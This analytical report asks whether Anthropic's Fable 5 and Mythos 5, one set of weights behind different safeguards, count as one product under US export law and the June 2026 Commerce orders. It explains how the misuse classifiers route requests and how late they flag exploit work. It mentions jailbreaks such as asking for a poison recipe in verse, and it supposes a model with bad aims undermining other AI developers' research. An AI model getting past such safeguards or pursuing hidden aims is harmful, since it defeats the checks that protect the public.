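# Whether an AI model with safeguards removed is the same product as its safeguarded version under regulation

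## What a safeguard is and how export law defines a controlled item

An AI developer can offer one trained model in several versions that differ only in their safeguards against misuse. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for users it had vetted. A regulator who wants to restrict such a model must say whether the versions are one product or two. A rule that treats them as one and is aimed at the more dangerous version also restricts the public version. If the regulator treats them as two, each needs its own rule, and a developer might take a model out of a rule's reach merely by adding a filter. Regulators have dealt with altered products before, but AI models are awkward because the alteration may consist of switching off, for one customer, a filter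 that runs on a separate computer.

### Where safeguards sit

A language model is a large network of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces useful answers. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The underlying model is this trained network without the filters and access rules that the developer puts around it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, place others around the model, and write others into the terms of use.

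The safeguards in the weights come from training. After the network has learned from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, and some of the good answers are refusals. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, not in a separate file that could be deleted, so copying the weights also copies the tendency.

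Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model itself, that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic described how they work on Fable 5 when it launched the model. The classifiers check each request. If it seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be part of an attempt at distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model on them), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch. Fable 5 still has its knowledge of the subject, but the user doesn't get access to it.

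The terms of use are another kind of safeguard. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, and it keeps the traffic on both versions for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and attacks spread over many requests. Such measures control who may use the model and let the developer find out later what people have asked, but they rarely block a particular answer.

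A less restricted version therefore usually keeps some safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's classifiers but keeps the data retention, and only vetted customers can use it. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for biologists without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. A copy of the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, keeps the refusal training but not the classifiers, vetting or logs, which remain on the developer's servers.

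### Four ways of removing them

"Safeguards removed" is a loose phrase. It covers at least four different acts, and they do different things to the weights.

The simplest way to remove a safeguard is to switch off a filter that sits outside the model. The developer either sends a customer's requests to the model without screening them or screens them with a classifier that blocks fewer subjects. The developer can do this for a single customer and undo it the same day. The model's weights don't change, so the filtered and unfiltered versions can run from the same copy of the file.

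A developer can also retrain the model to refuse less, which does change the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, an extra round of training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for customers who have authenticated themselves as defenders against cyberattacks. OpenAI says the fine-tuning both made the model less likely to refuse security work and gave it additional cyber capabilities. The result is therefore hard to treat as the old model minus a safeguard, because nobody could easily tell from the two sets of weights which changes reduced refusals and which added capabilities.

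The developer can also go back to a copy from before safety training. Developers save copies as training proceeds, and an early enough copy never learned to refuse. Its weights differ from those of the released model, but it is odd to say that its safeguards were removed, because the released model was made by altering the early copy. If a rule refers to "modified" models, how it applies depends heavily on which of the two the regulator takes as the starting point.

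Finally, a third party can alter the weights. This requires access to them, so it mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The third party trains the model further on examples of compliance, or edits the weights directly, and ends up with a different file. The developer has no part in this, may not know of it and cannot reverse it. Someone who runs the downloaded model without any filter has not changed the weights; that is the first act again, performed by someone other than the developer.

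A jailbreak differs from removing a safeguard because it uses a cleverly worded prompt to get past the safeguard and leaves the model's weights and filters unchanged. The effect may still be the same for the person who receives the answer, so jailbreaks often come up in arguments about whether the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions of a model really differ.

### The vocabulary of export control

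Much of the American argument about versions has taken place in export law, which had settled terms long before anyone applied them to AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Export controls apply to items. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and defines technology as including information, tangible or intangible, that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* uses the same three categories. It defines software as a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a commodity as any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. It does not define AI models separately. It lists "models" among the forms technology can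 take, alongside blueprints and diagrams, but the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996.

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The first matters most for comparing versions of a product. For export control, what an item is means its place on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item. Encryption software, for example, comes under 5D002, where 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and D for software. Many entries depend on a measurable property, such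 as speed or accuracy. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries to see whether the shipment needs a licence, meaning BIS's authorisation for that export.

Exporters classify their own items. They may ask BIS for a ruling, but an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any licence that the correct classification requires. Items that are subject to the regulations but fit no entry go into a residual class called EAR99, which needs no licence for most destinations unless the recipient or the use raises concerns. Software and information that are already published mostly fall outside the regulations, which matters to anyone who releases a model's weights for download.

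BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes directly. Giving a model's weights to a French engineer working in California would therefore be an export to France if the weights are technology, but on a plain reading it would not be if they are closer to object code.

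Writers who have looked at the question lean towards classifying a model as technology. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights fit export control most cleanly, because they are the technology itself. However, Mayer Brown notes that information counts as technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using some item, so a government that calls a model technology ought to be able to name the item.

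Release is the harder term to apply. Technology is released to a foreign person who inspects something that reveals it, or who receives it orally or in writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to say that a developer releases a model by letting a foreign person type questions into it, since the user sees only an answer and never the weights, the architecture or the source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions that support this view, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to such access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

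One counterargument is that access may amount to release, because someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation of it, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay raises this argument on the government's behalf and responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to source code. That response seems fair under the current text. It is weaker as policy, because distillation already happens at scale and lawmakers may well decide to treat it differently.

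Rozenshtein separates three things a control might cover: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any access to the running model. Content can be controlled because an answer containing information necessary for making or using a controlled item is technology, no matter who wrote it. The choice of target affects whether a control can distinguish a model with safeguards from its version without them. A control on weights cannot distinguish two versions that run from the same file. A control on outputs affects only the version that produces them, and a control on access can cover whichever versions its drafter chooses.

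Unlike the list-based controls described so far, an end-use control requires a licence because of what the recipient intends to do with the item. It can apply to any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. For example, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* forbids exporting any item without a licence if the exporter knows it is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Under such a rule, the regulator does not have to decide whether two versions are the same item, because the intended use triggers the licence requirement for either.

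The same rule lets BIS tell a company that specific exports now need a licence because the risk of such a use is unacceptable. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, that it does not publish them, and that they often precede a broader public restriction. The June 2026 export orders on both versions of Anthropic's model began with such a letter. A letter can name products directly, without an entry on the list, so whoever drafts it also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether versions of a model count as one product or several.

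### What the regulations have on altered items

The regulations contain no general rule for deciding when a changed item is still the same item. Some scattered provisions come close, but all of them were written with other goods in mind.

Under a note to BIS's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. Taken broadly, this would make every fine-tuned model a new item, even one fine-tuned only to correct a spelling mistake. The note's purpose is narrower, which is to establish that know-how for the modified design belongs to the new item. It also gives little help when someone switches off a classifier, because it is unclear whether the relevant design is that of the model or the whole service.

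A fuller comparison appears in the definition of "specially designed", a phrase that many entries on the list use to cover parts and software made for controlled goods. A part or piece of software can fall outside the definition if it matches one already used in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product. The two must have the same function and performance capabilities, and the same or equivalent form and fit. For software, form means design, logic flow and algorithms; fit means the ability to connect with other items; function is what the software does; and performance capability is how effectively it does it. Under these definitions, two versions of a model that share their weights appear similar in form but quite possibly different in function. However, the comparison applies only to the phrase "specially designed" and can't simply be used as a general test.

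The provision on software keys is perhaps the closest analogy. A key that lets a customer use a program has the same classification as the program, so a licence for either covers both. However, BIS excludes keys that unlock dormant functions from this rule, and warns that changing or adding features may affect an item's classification. Removing a classifier is a bit like unlocking a dormant function, because the model already had the ability but the customer could not use it. The analogy is limited because a customer who buys a program receives a copy, including its dormant functions, while a customer of Mythos 5 receives only answers.

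### Three tests of sameness

Regulators and companies that argue over whether two versions are the same rarely define "the same". They usually have one of three tests in mind, and people who use different tests can misunderstand each other for a long time.

One test treats two versions as the same product if they run on the same weights, whatever other software surrounds them. Under this test, a company that serves one set of weights through two web addresses, with a classifier on only the first, has one product. If it then retrains the model to use fewer semicolons, it has a new product, although no customer will notice. The test is easy to apply for anyone who can inspect the weights, but outsiders usually cannot.

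Under another test, two versions are the same product if a user can get the same capability from both. Much of the control list works this way, because it describes goods by performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Production methods that reach only 399 are not controlled, but the additional methods needed to reach 400 are. Suppose a chemistry tutor model has two versions. Asked about a certain poison, the filtered version explains why it is toxic and the unfiltered version explains how to make it, so under this test they are two products. Then a student finds that the filtered version also gives the recipe if he asks for it in verse. Whether they are still two products depends on whether the test is based on what an ordinary user can get or what a determined one can, and on how much work the determined user has to do.

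Under the last test, a regulator compares the risk each version poses given who actually has it. This resembles the questions in export law about who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Suppose a developer gives an unfiltered model to twelve engineers at a water company, after checking their identities, and logs everything they ask. It gives the filtered model to ten million strangers, a few of whom will try to break the filter. The two versions may well pose about the same risk, and the filtered one could pose more. Besides examining the model, the regulator needs the customer list and an estimate of how well the filter holds, and she has to reassess the risk whenever either changes.

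## Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one underlying model in two versions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. Its announcement described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted "in some areas". In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped then to offer similar abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse, and Fable 5 was the result. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 as an upgrade.

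### One set of weights

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the models, states that Fable 5 has the same model weights as Mythos 5, plus additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. This is more exact than "the same underlying model", a phrase a developer might also use for two models that shared most of their training but were fine-tuned differently, like GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber. The *System Card* calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "configurations" of one language model, and Anthropic charges the same price for both. However, the company's announcement also refers to "both models", so its choice of noun doesn't reliably show how many models exist.

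Outsiders cannot check the weights. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The claim therefore depends on Anthropic's word, though there is little reason to doubt it. The company has repeated it for each later pair, and running one set of weights behind two sets of filters is cheaper than training two models. The claim is also slightly awkward for the company, since a regulator who wants to restrict both versions can quote it.

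Anthropic tested different versions of the model for different subjects. For hacking skills, the system card gives scores only for Mythos 5, with safeguards off. For biology and chemistry, the experts and trial teams who probed the model for help with weapons used an earlier copy that Anthropic calls "helpful-only", which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also used that copy for the automated tests on known weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons and for an exercise in which biologists used the model on a beneficial problem. For alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends, the company relied mostly on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same.

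The shared weights matter most if someone steals them. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A thief would gain as much from stealing Fable 5's weights as from stealing Mythos 5's.

### What happens to a request

Suppose someone using the Fable 5 app asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a web browser. Anthropic screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. All traffic first goes through a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes the text. If the probe flags the conversation, a classifier checks it too, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. If it blocks, it sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead and notifies the user. A Glasswing partner who sends the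 same request to Mythos 5 gets the stronger model's answer.

The block doesn't always come at the start. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes classifiers that screen each prompt before it reaches Fable 5. That can't be quite right for cybersecurity, because a probe has nothing to read until the model has begun to process the prompt. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only after 27 turns on average. Until then, a Fable 5 user would presumably have been working with exactly what a Mythos 5 user has.

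The biology and chemistry classifiers cover a much wider range of requests. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but at this launch it decided that blocking only those might no longer be enough. This was partly because, in a test, its models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any explicit training for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore hands most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many from students and doctors with no bad intentions. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model quickly.

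Requests that look like part of a distillation attempt also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic worries that someone could release the resulting rival model without comparable safeguards.

The system card describes a fourth classifier that the announcement leaves out. It covers work that could speed up the development of frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article about the launch in the newsletter Interconnects, calls the cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and notes that they notify users when they trigger. It mainly criticizes the fourth safeguard, which it calls the damaging part of the safety story. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed this safeguard so that it hands requests to an Opus model, as the others do.

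When developers build software on Fable 5 through its programming interface (API), the system by default refuses a flagged request and returns a reason. Opus 4.8 answers only if the developer has set up a fallback. This caused trouble for independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts and Opus 4.8 answered others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who overlooked it could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

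Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, which complicates the idea that the public version is simply Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Applying the weights test to the whole service means comparing the one set of weights behind Mythos 5 with the two behind Fable 5.

### Ordinary sessions and the rest

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. In the rest, the company says, Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. Someone redrafting a lease or tidying up a spreadsheet could not tell which version they were using. A regulator who sampled sessions at random would nearly always find the two versions behaving as one product.

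But the conduct that worries her, such as attacks on computer networks or work on pathogens, lies almost entirely in the remaining 50 sessions or fewer, where the two versions behave differently. Their typical behaviour therefore suggests that they are one product, while the rare cases suggest that they are two. Both samples are valid, but the rare cases seem to be better evidence for a rule about dangerous capability, because typical sessions rarely involve it.

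Most of those 50 sessions are probably harmless, because Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch innocent requests. The 5% is an average over all the sessions in that early data. A novelist might never trigger the fallback, while a company that tests other firms' defences by attacking them would trigger it constantly, much as the safeguards flagged over 99% of the attempts on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

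When a request is blocked, the difference between the two versions depends on what replaces the blocked answer. Anthropic ran a set of offensive cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that refuses flagged requests without passing them on, and Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests, so the results cover only users who ask openly and don't measure how well the filter resists jailbreaks.

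With the fallback switched on, a Fable 5 user gets help from Opus 4.8 instead of none. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on those tasks should be about the same as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. That gap is very large on some tests. When asked to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. The scores were closer on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known weakness from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the fallback by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That fits the Firefox result but is too strong as a general claim, because Opus 4.8 can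 do a good deal of this work. Its own safeguards may be part of what limits a Fable 5 user.

The version with more safeguards is not safer in every respect. Anthropic lists two ways Fable 5's general release could lead to harm that it had not needed to consider for Mythos Preview, which only a few partners could use. If the model had bad aims of its own, it could undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions in governments that rely on it heavily. Anthropic rates the overall risk of this sort as very low, but the risks come from how many people use the model and for what, so a filter on hacking requests does not address them.

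### More than two versions

In June 2026 there were at least five arrangements of the underlying model. They included Fable 5, Mythos 5, a planned version for biologists and a helpful-only copy, along with two ways of handling a blocked request.

| Version | Cyber classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | On; Opus 4.8 answers | On; Opus 4.8 answers | Shared |
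| Fable 5 through the API, default setting | On; request refused | On; request refused | Shared |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Off | On, going by the announcement | Shared |
| Planned version for biologists | On | Off | Shared |
| Helpful-only copy for testing | Off | Off | Earlier copy, without training to refuse |

Anthropic had not settled what to call the biologists' version. One part of the announcement describes it as Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed, and another describes it as Mythos 5 with those safeguards removed. Both descriptions are accurate, but if the second name remains in use, "Mythos 5" will refer both to a version that helps with hacking and restricts biology and to one that does the reverse.

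These two versions can't be ranked from more to less restricted, because each permits something that the other blocks. Each classifier that Anthropic can switch on or off separately also doubles the number of possible versions, so four classifiers allow sixteen combinations on the same weights, not counting changes to how strict each classifier is.

Read literally, a rule restricting "the model without safeguards" would miss every version that customers can use. Mythos 5, the product that would prompt such a rule, still has its refusal training, and Anthropic still vets its users and keeps their traffic. The rule would cover only the helpful-only copy, which is a test copy inside the company. Even that copy only comes close to the description, because it considered refusing, or doing worse than it could, on a small fraction of the dual-use and harmful biology tasks.

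A broader reading would cover any version that lacks a safeguard found in Fable 5. That would include Mythos 5, as the drafter presumably intended. It would also include the biologists' version, even if the drafter was thinking only of cyberattacks, and perhaps any later version of Fable whose filter Anthropic has narrowed so that it no longer blocks harmless requests such as chemistry homework.

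Anthropic's own descriptions are also inconsistent. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says in the introduction that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users, but a page later describes it as having no safeguards. The second description is shorthand for a test setting, which an engineer would understand. A lawyer who copied it into an order would be making a mistake, because the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, which suggests that some safeguards remained.

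A product name isn't enough to define what a rule covers, because the safeguards can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic changed Fable 5's AI-development safeguard two days after launch. The model was later unavailable for a time, and before bringing it back Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block a behaviour described in an outside report. A rule written for "Fable 5" on 9 June would by then have covered a somewhat different service on the same weights. A more durable rule would state which requests a version must block and how reliably.

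### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, again with identical weights. It now lets all users of Fable, the public version, look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks other dual-use cyber work. The new boundary is roughly between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

The company also made the filters interrupt people less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Yet Anthropic says in the system card that it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Both can be true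 if the classifiers covered the same dangers but intervened on fewer harmless questions. A statement that two models have the same safeguards can therefore leave out large changes in how often those safeguards intervene.

In September, another route to the less restricted version opened. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. These customers don't need to qualify for direct access to Mythos 5.1. They get its abilities for one defensive task, and the product's limits partly replace the vetting used elsewhere. A rule based on access would need to specify whether these customers count as having access to Mythos.

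The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from 9 November 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic repeats that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and says it can offer Fable to everyone because of its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

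The two rounds of cuts have greatly reduced how often Fable blocks requests. For every 100 cyber requests that Fable 5 would have blocked, Fable 5.1 would block about 40 and Fable 5.2 about 16. For biology, the figures are 15 and 9. These are rough estimates, because the September cyber figure applies only to some users and the biology figure includes medical questions. At launch, Fable and Mythos differed in 50 of every 1,000 sessions. That number may have fallen to about ten, although the cuts were measured in blocks rather than sessions. The two versions are therefore harder to tell apart in ordinary use, but if Anthropic is right about robustness, they still differ as much as before on the requests the safeguards are meant to stop.

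The fallback model for blocked biology requests has also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cyber requests, so the service sold as Fable 5.2 uses three underlying models.

Anthropic handled AI research differently this time, by limiting the model's gains in certain research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those areas is roughly level with Opus 5.5. This limit is in the weights, so Mythos 5.2 has it too, and Anthropic can't lift it for a trusted customer by switching off a classifier. It is hard to say whether such a limit counts as a safeguard or just makes the model worse at some tasks.

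In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evaluation organisation METR as saying that the early version it tested was stronger at AI research than the released model. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the final version to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. The version METR tested has different weights from both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a rule that covered only those two names would not apply to it.

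## The June 2026 export orders on both versions

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring export licences for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5 alone on 26 June and lifted it for both versions on 30 June. The public learned the wording of these letters mostly from journalists who had obtained copies.

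### Three letters in eighteen days

Lutnick addressed the 12 June "is informed" letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its central requirement. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this covered exports, transfers between or within foreign countries, and deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to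 comply.

Lutnick put both versions under the same requirement and identified them only by their trade names. Harvard Law Review quotes the phrase "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". He did not describe a set of weights, a level of ability or a missing safeguard. Anthropic could tell from the names which services to switch off, but the scope of the order was unclear. Suppose Anthropic had then put a stricter filter in front of the same weights and sold the result under a new name. The order would have covered that product if "model" means the weights, but if it means the named product, Anthropic could have started selling the new one immediately.

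The licence requirement did not apply to US citizens inside the United States, but Anthropic had no way to identify them. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers and that its other models were unaffected.

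Two weeks later Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The group had been larger earlier in the month, when about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" (the chance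 that a product reaches someone other than its approved recipient) and that Lutnick could change the annex at any time.

Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter. The other requirements were to "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), so Fable 5 stayed restricted by default. He referred several times to the "Covered Models", for instance when reserving the right to adjust their licence requirements. The published quotations contain no definition of the term, but he almost certainly meant the two models in the 12 June letter, because no other Anthropic model had a licence requirement to adjust.

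Anthropic also uses the term "Covered Models" in its data-retention policy, for models whose capabilities call for additional safeguards, and it designated both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as such on 9 June. Lutnick may have borrowed the term or arrived at it independently, since "covered" is common in legal definitions. Anthropic and Lutnick each apply the term to both versions, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

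On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both versions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting on the letter for Reuters, say Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW adds that Anthropic must proactively detect and address security risks. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane object that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

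Fable 5 became available to the general public again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, even though it no longer required a licence. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the rest of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The less restricted version was thus again available to fewer users, this time by informal agreement.

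### Four days with only Mythos 5 back

Between 26 and 30 June, the listed institutions could use the version without cyber classifiers, but no customer could use the version with them. During those four days, the rules required a licence in the following cases.

| Person who would get access | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | No | No |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | No | Yes |
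| Foreign employee of Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Any other foreign person | Yes | Yes |

The table shows that Commerce had not forbidden Americans to use Fable 5. They lost access because they shared it with a huge number of people whose nationality Anthropic could not check. Mythos 5 went to organisations that Anthropic already knew, and their foreign staff were exempt, so nobody had to check nationality. The number of users explains much of this odd result, regardless of which version was more dangerous.

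It does not explain the treatment of foreign employees. From 26 June, for example, a Polish analyst at an electricity company on the list could ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit and test it against her employer's systems. She needed a licence to ask Fable 5, which would have passed the request to a weaker model. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with the weights of Mythos 5 but needed a licence for those of Fable 5, even though they are the same weights.

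Perhaps Commerce regarded the versions as two items. The 26 June letter supports this, since Lutnick exempted one named model and left the other under the controls. After the controls ended, he said on social media that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. If he had thought of the two as one item, he would already have approved it for some users on 26 June, and only a decision about other users would have remained. Between the letter and the end of the controls, Anthropic had improved Fable 5's classifier, and nothing suggests that it retrained the model. The improved classifier is a reason to release Fable 5 only if Commerce was assessing the classifier as part of the item.

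Commerce may instead have regarded both versions as one item and focused on who received it. "Trusted partners", "diversion risks" and the list of approved organisations all concern recipients. So did some of the original worry, as Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. On this reading, the four days look much less strange. Around 100 known institutions had an unfiltered model, and the alternative was to give hundreds of millions of unknown users a filtered one whose filter someone had just bypassed. Wingrove and Metz inferred that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits on it.

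But if the recipient was what mattered, the Polish analyst should have been cleared for both versions. It is hard to think of a risk she would pose with Fable 5 but not with Mythos 5. Most likely, nobody at Commerce worked out a theory. The negotiators dealt first with the cyber defenders, who had an urgent need and a short list of names, and left the public version for the following week. The gap probably made no difference to the analyst, because someone with Mythos 5 has little use for Fable 5.

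The orders can be read as treating the two versions as one item with different users or as two separate items. The first reading better explains the reasons Commerce gave, while the second better fits its wording. The reasons probably deserve more weight, because Commerce was relying on a rule about who might end up using a product, and an official applying such a rule can name two products in a letter without considering whether they are the same.

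Four members of the House, from both parties, were no more precise in their letter of 18 June, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Its heading names both versions, followed by the singular "Model". The opening paragraph refers to "a single AI model", but the second question refers to "those models". The members asked Lutnick twelve questions, several of them pointed, but did not ask whether he had restricted one model or two.

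### Weights, answers or access

Lutnick called the item he was controlling a "Model". He might have meant any of Rozenshtein's three targets: the weights, the answers or access to the running model. Mayer Brown regards the word as a departure because Commerce had previously targeted weights or source code and had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

If he meant the weights, the two versions are one item, but the order would hardly have affected the public, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

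On this theory, too, the 26 June letter left the order with very little practical effect. Once Lutnick had cleared Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5, they could handle the same file that Fable 5 runs on. The remaining requirement could still have stopped Anthropic from sending a copy of the weights abroad, but the company was not trying to do that. It was trying to let the public query Fable 5 again, and Lutnick restricted that for another four days, so he can hardly have been concerned with the weights alone.

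If he meant dangerous answers, the two versions differ. Suppose an engineer in Lisbon with access to both asks each for working exploit code. Mythos 5 writes it, and on Rozenshtein's account the code may itself be controlled technology. Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Commerce left unrestricted throughout. So as long as the filter works, Fable 5 adds nothing in this case that needs a licence.

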